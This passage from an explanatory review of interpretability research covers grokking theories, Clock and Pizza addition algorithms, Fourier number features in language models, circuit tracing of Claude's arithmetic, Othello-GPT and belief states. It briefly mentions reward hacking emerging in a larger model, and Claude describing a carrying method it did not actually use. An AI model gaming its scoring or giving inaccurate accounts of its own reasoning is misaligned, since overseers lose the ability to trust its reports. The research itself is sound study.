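where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the prediction loss by making its logits larger, but this normally requires larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits from smaller weights. Training should eventually favour the more efficient circuit, even when both circuits answer every training question correctly.

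In their account, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network therefore memorises first, then gradually shifts weight to the generalising circuit. They built a simple simulation with both properties, and it grokked. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed.

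The theory also predicts when memorisation should win. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while the trigonometric algorithm is the same for 1,000 pairs as for 10,000. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They measured efficiency directly. Networks trained on random answers, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that used the trigonometric algorithm did not.
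- They trained a network on all the pairs until it was perfect, then continued on a small subset. Below a certain size, its accuracy on the other pairs collapsed almost to zero. They called this "ungrokking". As predicted, the size at which it happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.
- They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended up with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%, as if both circuits were active. They called this "semi-grokking".

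Ungrokking is the strongest of these results because nobody had reported it before and the theory predicted it in detail. The theory predicted semi-grokking less firmly, since it also allowed one circuit to dominate. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation is incomplete because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They also didn't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

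Other researchers have tried to describe the effect of weight decay more exactly. Musat (2025) proved in *The Geometry of Grokking* that, after memorisation, training in effect minimises the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. The proof applies only in the limit of very small learning rates and very weak weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts the length of the delay from the ratio of the weights' size after memorising to their size after generalising. Networks that learned to multiply modulo 97 had much larger weights after memorising than networks that learned to add, and their delay was about 3,320 steps, compared with 960 for addition.

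### Grokking while the weights grow

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already linked grokking to the size of the weights. They controlled the size of the starting weights to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in networks trained on arithmetic. These results seemed to show that weights have to shrink to the right size before a network can generalise.

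In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without attention to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weights grew throughout training, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

Their explanation is that the network starts out "lazy". A lazy network fits its training data while barely changing the features it computes, so it combines the mostly random features that it started with. Its weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that its output is nearly linear in the change:

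f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This can be enough to fit the training examples but not to find the rule behind them. Later in training the approximation breaks down, the network learns features that suit the task, and it generalises. Kumar and colleagues expect a delay when the starting features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalise eventually but not immediately.

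Multiplying the network's output by a constant can control the delay in generalising. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change, which is called lazy training. With a small constant, the network has to learn new features from the start. Changing only this constant removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which would explain the earlier results about weight size.

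This is good evidence that slow feature learning can cause the delay and that shrinking weights are not essential. It does not explain why so many networks need weight decay to generalise at all. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy phase. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally describes the same two stages, and in its account weight decay can trigger or speed up the move from the first to the second.

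### When the arithmetic runs out of digits

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a more mundane reason why networks can fail to generalise without weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, the easiest way to lower its loss is to scale up all its logits by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. They found that training then moves mostly in this direction, so the network learns little that would help it generalise.

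Eventually the logits become too large for the computer's arithmetic. To calculate the loss, softmax adds up one exponential for each possible answer. If the correct answer's exponential is more than about ten million times larger than the others, 32-bit arithmetic loses the others in rounding. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer produces a gradient. When this happens to enough examples, the network stops improving. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

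Two changes to training tested the explanation. The first replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. Networks that had been stuck now grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. The second removed the part of each update that pointed along the current weights, which mainly scales up the logits. These networks generalised without a long delay.

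This explains several earlier results. Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same direction that scaling grows them, but it prevents the collapse only once the two effects balance. Networks trained on squared error, like those of Kumar and colleagues, can grok without weight decay because oversized outputs increase their loss. With a large enough dataset, a network can also generalise before its logits grow too large, which may be why Power and colleagues' best-known run succeeded without weight decay.

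Prieto and colleagues also showed that the delay isn't inherent to modular addition. When they represented each number by 14 random binary digits instead of its own input, memorising became harder, and accuracy on the training and test data rose together. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) likewise shortened or removed the delay by restricting the network's design to match the symmetries of the task.

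These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Circuit efficiency best explains which solution the network ends up with when there is weight decay, and ungrokking is hard to explain without something like it. Lazy learning and logit scaling better explain why that solution takes so long to appear. The claim that grokking requires weight decay, or a fall in the size of the weights, has not held up.

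### Compression follows generalisation

When a network groks, its weight matrices also become simpler. Researchers measure this with effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Effective rank falls around the time test accuracy rises, so some researchers suggested that pressure towards simpler matrices causes grokking.

Mehendale and Chopra tested this on one-layer transformers like the one Nanda and colleagues used. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised their training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix leading into the MLP layer fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, regardless of when that happened. The rank began to fall before the network reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29 networks, test accuracy had already started to rise by then. From step 4,000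 onwards, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked, compared with 15–23% in seven that memorised without ever generalising.

Timing alone can't rule out a causal role for compression, so they also limited the rank of a matrix from the start. If compression caused grokking, this should have made it happen sooner. Limiting the MLP's input matrix to rank 32, more than twice what the final solution needs, made almost no difference, and tighter limits delayed grokking or made it less reliable. Limiting the rank of the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. They limited the rank by writing the matrix as a product, which by itself changes the speed of learning, so they compared these networks with ones that used the same kind of product without a rank limit. Without this comparison, low rank would wrongly have seemed to speed up grokking in another network they tested.

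Compression therefore looks like a result of grokking rather than its cause, at least in modular arithmetic, the only kind of task studied. The size of the final solution also fits the trigonometric algorithm. Each transformer used about four frequencies, and each frequency needs a sine and a cosine, so the algorithm should take up about eight directions, which is roughly the number the embedding needed.

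### Could researchers see an abrupt change coming?

Nanda and colleagues were also interested in the abilities and bad habits that large models sometimes gain suddenly as they grow or train for longer. They cite an experiment in which making a model only 30% larger could lead to reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how it is scored. If such changes build up gradually inside a model, a suitable measurement might reveal them before they affect its behaviour.

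The study by Nanda and colleagues is evidence that this kind of hidden build-up can happen, but their method couldn't have given a warning. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues needed to know the five key frequencies before they could calculate either loss, and they acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work and covered only one task.

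They suggested three ways to extend the approach to large models. Researchers might reverse-engineer large models well enough to repeat the analysis. They might use small models to learn what to measure in large ones, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. Or they might find measures that work for any task, or that come from automated analysis and don't require people to understand the mechanism. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda found the insights about grokking less interesting than the proof that researchers could reverse-engineer a trained network in such detail.

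A useful warning sign of grokking must also be absent when a network isn't about to grok. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how closely a network's weights resemble simple waves, which, unlike restricted loss, doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. The measure rose before grokking in nearly all the transformers that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did.

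## Do other networks, including large language models, add in the same way?

Nanda and colleagues trained transformers with weight decay and found the same algorithm in every one that generalised. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different algorithm when they changed how attention worked.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every position always received the same weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The standard transformer then added angles, a method they call the Clock, which relies on attention to multiply the two numbers' coordinates. Fixed attention can't do this, so the second network learned a method that avoids the multiplication.

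### The Pizza algorithm

A 12-hour clock face illustrates the method. To add two numbers, the network finds the point halfway between them. For 1 + 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 2 from the centre. For 12 + 4, it lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. For 10 + 6, it lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All three sums come to 4, and all three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

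At frequency k, with w = 2πk/59, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The angle here is half the one the network needs. It can double the angle by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which requires only absolute values, and ReLU neurons can compute those easily. The two algorithms give these logits for a possible answer c:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
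- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness. On the clock face, 11 + 5 also comes to 4, but 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a very weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every answer right.

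### Telling the two algorithms apart

A plot of the embeddings can't distinguish the algorithms, because both use circles. Zhong and colleagues used two other measures.

The first compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two inputs. The Pizza starts by averaging the embeddings of a and b, so a small change to either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of a small change to a depends on b. The logits' responses to changes in a and b had a similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard transformer.

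The second measure is how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. It should be low for the Pizza, because the extra factor depends only on a − b. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

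Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. They suggest that extra width makes the rest of the network more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

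Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was 6–12% for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail. A network can therefore add perfectly without using the algorithm that researchers expect. These percentages don't measure how common the Clock is in ordinary transformers, because many of the networks had weakened attention and the test for circles was strict.

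### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is a group operation, which is a rule that meets certain conditions and combines two elements of a set. Another is carrying out two permutations, or rearrangements, one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks without attention to combine pairs of the 120 permutations of five objects.

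They proposed a general version of the Clock, in which a matrix ρ(a) represents each permutation a, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the Clock.

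The evidence was similar to the evidence for modular addition. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70%. Networks trained from different seeds used different sets of matrices and learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles ("weak universality") but not specific circuits ("strong universality").

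In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. For example, all the permutations that put object 5 in position 1 form one such coset. A neuron adds one number that depends on the first permutation to another that depends on the second, and the two cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the coset. With 25 tests of this kind, one for each object and position, the network can identify any of the 120 permutations without multiplying matrices.

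Both explanations could look right because they can predict the same outputs. If the coset tests give each possible answer one point for every position where it agrees with the correct permutation, then the trace for the set of matrices that mattered most in Chughtai and colleagues' network always equals this score minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every logit doesn't change the network's predictions, so researchers have to examine the neurons, not the logits, to tell which method the network uses.

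Stander and colleagues wrote that even here it was "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". The disagreement also weakens other explanations supported mainly by matching logits and successful ablations. The original account of modular addition is somewhat better supported because it includes formulas for most of the individual neurons.

Cosets may also connect the Clock and the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for example, that a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In the network that added modulo 113, the numbers 17, 25 and 33 were at almost the same angle at frequency 14, so that frequency roughly gives the remainder after division by 8.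 Other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and only one answer fits them all. The paper also reports that neurons from a Pizza network look almost identical to simpler neurons once the numbers are reordered. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

### Looking for what separate training runs share

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, made this choice of detail explicit by looking only for properties that stay the same across training runs. The method has three steps:

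1. Find the directions in a layer's activations that both vary a lot and strongly affect the output. Together, the leading ones form the "core".
2. Test the core with ablations. It is sufficient if the model still works when only the core is left, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to near chance.
3. Fit a simple linear rule to the activity inside the core and compare the rule across models.

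Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers to predict a sequence that moved randomly between four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional activations. The cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions but contained almost the same information (a correlation of about 0.99).

Three transformers that learned to add modulo 53 also had compact cores. In each core, Schiffman fitted a rule for moving from one number to the next. When the networks grokked, this rule became a set of rotations, which differed between networks. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came to use nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies. Spreading the computation over more frequencies allows a smaller total squared weight. The number of frequencies in a trained network may therefore depend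 partly on when training stopped.

The rotations are weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than they seem. Any exact linear rule for adding 1 must return to its starting point after 53 steps, so it must consist of rotations. Finding such a rule in a small core suggests that the network represents numbers cyclically, but both a Clock network and a Pizza network should have one.

Schiffman also applied the method to six released language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Flipping it made the models write phrases such as "all men is created equal". Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. This is good evidence that separately trained language models can share a simple variable, though Schiffman had to choose the task and the output to measure before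 looking for it.

### Waves in a language model's numbers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to add numbers up to 260. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they found that the model used waves to do this. This is surprising because ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a language model has no obvious reason to put numbers on circles.

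For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or of all numbers ending in 8. Long waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and short ones, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, helped to fix its last digit. The researchers tested this by removing long or short waves from different parts of the model, which normally got 99.7% of answers right:

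| Removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the explanation too. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were wrong by less than 6.

GPT-2-XL combines waves in the same way as the small transformers, but its short periods reflect the decimal system, while the small transformers' frequencies varied from one seed to another. GPT-2-XL also estimates the size of the answer, which has no counterpart in modular addition.

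Zhou and colleagues then trained the same design from scratch on only addition. The resulting model reached 94.4% accuracy and had no such short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 did much worse from scratch, at 54%, but reached 100% with number embeddings from a pretrained model. A network trained only on ordinary sums would therefore have been a poor guide to how GPT-2-XL adds.

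### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three released models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They found that the models represented each number a from 0 to 99 by its size and its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To test whether the models used this helix, the researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix values for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied the full activations. A curve fitted with powers of the number instead of waves raised it by only 3.1.

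Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the helices for a and b to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19–27 convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models they studied use the Clock algorithm.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the models have circles for a and b and later have one for a + b, but they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate how the models get from one to the other. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step. MLPs do most of it in GPT-J, whereas attention did the multiplying in the small Clock network, so GPT-J could be using something closer to the Pizza, or another method. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.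 Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three models and concluded that the models combine many rules of thumb held in individual neurons.

All these sums used numbers short enough to be single tokens. When a model reads numbers digit by digit, it also has to handle carrying. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on such sums processed each digit in a separate stream. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research on sums of around ten digits, where answers tend to be off by one because noise disturbs an internal signal for the carry. Addition modulo 113 with one token per number involves no carrying, so it doesn't help explain these errors.

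### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's MLPs with a type of transcoder and then follows the connections between the transcoder's features.

Researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which indicated that the answer ended in 5. Together, the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

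The combination of a rough size and an exact last digit closely matches what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. But the researchers describe the last-digit step as a memorised lookup table, with no rotation or trigonometry. The method may explain part of this difference, because a transcoder might divide a circle into separate features that look like the entries of a table.

The same feature for 6 and 9 was active in many other contexts, including one where the model predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal began. This reuse could not have appeared in a network trained only on sums, because such a network never has to detect that a text calls for addition.

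### Why language models have these waves

A wave in a model's embeddings may have nothing to do with arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text. People probably write round numbers more often, which alone would produce this pattern.

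They therefore tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the remainder after division by 10, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had even stronger waves but scored close to 0. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared overall, the transformer still had the waves but its score fell to chance.

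Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including one by Nanda and colleagues and one by Zhou and colleagues, for inferring useful structure from waves alone. The warning is fair for plots of embeddings, but both studies also showed that removing particular waves made the model's answers worse.

They also trained transformers from scratch on addition. When numbers were long enough to be split into three-digit tokens, the networks reliably learned embeddings that revealed remainders, because they had to add each pair of tokens modulo 1,000, allowing for any carry. When every number was a single token, the result depended on the seed and the training method, and one network grokked while another with a different seed never generalised. Zhou and colleagues' networks also had one token per number, which probably explains why they didn't learn short waves from scratch. Modular addition is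 a less artificial task than it looks, since some ordinary sums involve it.

### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

Grokking is hard to define for a large language model. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that a model usually sees each piece of training text only about once, so it doesn't spend a long period training on a fixed set of examples it has already memorised. The text also covers many subjects and contains near-duplicates, so it is hard to tell which test questions are really new.

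*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for a similar delay. It followed models with 35 to 130 million parameters as they learned five points of English grammar, and divided the test examples according to the models' exposure to related material in the training text. The models became highly accurate on the "training" group before the other group. But they could have seen the relevant rule elsewhere, so the delay may only mean that they learned less familiar cases later.

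The evidence on numbers, however, shows no sign of grokking. Fu and colleagues tracked the waves and the readable remainders through a transformer's pretraining on ordinary text, and both grew smoothly. This is only one ability in one fairly small model, but it is the closest comparison with modular addition.

### What carried over

Large language models resemble the small transformers most in how they represent numbers. Several large models place numbers on circles and depend on those circles to add, although the circles' periods come from the decimal system and the models also track the numbers' size. No study has shown that large models use the whole algorithm. The step that would identify it has not been found in GPT-J and looks more like a lookup table in Claude.

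The small transformer also gave researchers a method for studying language models. Zhou and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to a language model's activations and then removed selected frequencies, much as Nanda and colleagues had done. They found structure that few people would have thought to look for in a model trained on ordinary text. The removal step is necessary because a Fourier transform alone finds the same waves in a table of word counts.

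## What can be learned from games and data invented for an experiment?

Researchers who trained networks on modular addition knew the answer to every sum, but not what the networks would compute along the way. Some synthetic tasks also give researchers an intermediate result to look for, because their data come from a process with a hidden state, such as the position of the discs in a board game. The network receives only a list of moves, but researchers can calculate the position after each move and check whether the network has computed it too.

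Researchers usually check whether the network represents the hidden state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state from the network's activations. To find out whether the network also uses this information, they change the activations so that the probe predicts a different state, and see whether the network's output changes to match.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a network that predicts sequences only memorises statistical patterns or also builds a model of the process behind them. It uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each player places discs to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves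 doesn't directly show which discs are black.

Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can move to. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because another version never saw a game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

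Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use one direction per answer, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer of neurons were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, these probes were wrong on more than 25%, so the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned and not from the probes.

To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the probe reported the opposite colour for one disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

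### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was non-linear. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works almost perfectly on the same network if it uses different labels. Instead of asking whether a disc is black or white, it asks whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is:

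| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The players take turns, so "mine" means black at one move and white at the next. Working out the colour requires combining the direction for "mine" with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The non-linear probes had been computing the colour from these themselves.

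The new labels also made the network easier to control. Li and colleagues had altered the activations in many small steps, using the probe as a guide. Nanda and colleagues just added the direction for "mine" or "yours", which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues knew the true state of the board but did not find how the network stored it, because they used the obvious labels, which were the wrong ones.

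### A patchwork of rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but they don't show how it computes the board. The model can't update the board move by move through a whole game, as a person would, because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier moves, and there are eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Finding the empty squares is the easy part, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer pass on the list of earlier moves, and a probe applied immediately after them distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

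Working out who owns each disc is harder, and the network seems to use many local rules. Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 found one that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't apply this rule elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

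The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a more compact method, but their best guess was that it has only a large collection of rules. If so, it could represent the board accurately in nearly every game and still fail in rare positions that its rules don't cover.

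Nanda and colleagues found another sign of mixed methods. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut might be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it was still using that representation.

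Larger networks can learn the board too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they developed very similar representations of the board. But these models also learned from lists of moves, so this is only weak evidence about whether a language model keeps track of a situation described in ordinary prose.

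### Keeping track of probabilities

The moves in a game of Othello determine the position exactly, but in most sequences the past only makes some hidden states more likely than others. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers track the probabilities of these hidden states. They generated their data with hidden Markov models. At each step, such a model emits a token and either moves to a new hidden state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

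One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are Zero, One and Random, named after what comes next. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point should give each state a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are called a belief state, and the rule for updating them after seeing a token x is

new η = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, and each entry of the table Tₓ is the probability that the process emits x while moving from one particular state to another.

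If the first digit is 0, the process may have been in Zero, which always emits 0 and leads to One (probability 1/3), or in Random, which emits 0 half the time and then leads to Zero (probability 1/6). Dividing both by their sum, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the process is now in One and 1/3 that it is now in Zero. If the next digit is 1, the process must have been in One, so it is now in Random.

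| Digits seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. If the next digit is 0, the digit after that must be 0 in the "0, 1" row and 1 in the "1, 0" row. Even a network trained only to predict the next token therefore benefits from keeping the two cases distinct, because the difference affects its prediction one step later.

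### A fractal in the residual stream

When a process has three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues used such a process, called Mess3, for their main experiment. It emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then has an 85% chance of emitting the letter that matches its current state. If the first letter is A, for example, the probability of state A rises from 1/3 to 0.85.

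Each letter maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle. Repeating these maps with three letters produces a fractal, a shape made of ever smaller copies of itself. The theory therefore predicts an intricate pattern that researchers can calculate without looking at a network.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream on sequences from Mess3. They then fitted a linear map from its final activations to the three correct probabilities. The resulting points closely matched the predicted fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. The map also worked on the 80% of examples they had held back. When they shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fit alone could not have produced the fractal.

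Mess3 has a weakness as a test because its belief states and next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe can't show which the network represents. A second process gives better evidence. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but were a poor match for distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers.

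They showed that their networks contain belief states. They didn't alter those states to see whether the predictions changed, so they didn't show that the networks use them.

### Belief states in released language models

In September 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for the same structure in six released models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*). Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. They didn't train the models on this kind of data, so each model had to learn the process from its prompt.

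The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. By then, they were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that knows the process but remembers only the last few letters. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

Part of this high score doesn't depend on the model tracking anything before the previous letter, since the probes also did surprisingly well on most sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. For most of the processes, the probes scored higher on the real sequences, and the gap was generally larger where the theory predicted it would be.

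Balcells and colleagues also ran the test that the earlier study lacked. When they replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one, the models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But changing a belief usually also changes the probabilities for the next letter, and they couldn't show that the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

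This is an unusually direct case of transfer, since a theory tested on tiny networks correctly predicted where to look in much larger ones. But the sequences were still artificial, and the researchers chose them partly because the models could predict them. The evidence for ordinary text is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might have this kind of geometry, and describes the evidence as preliminary.

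The main difficulty is that nobody knows the hidden states behind English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way to add a hidden state with known rules to text that still looks natural. A language model writes ordinary text while researchers steer it along one of eight unrelated feature directions, and a Markov process they designed determines when the direction changes.

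### Five invented skills

Invented data can also help researchers choose between network designs. Academic researchers often compare designs by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, found that changing only the random seed could move these models' scores by up to 4 points on some standard benchmarks and 9 on one retrieval test. Differences between designs are often only about 2 points, so they may be due to chance.

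Allen-Zhu's alternative was to train models with up to about 100 million parameters on five synthetic tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

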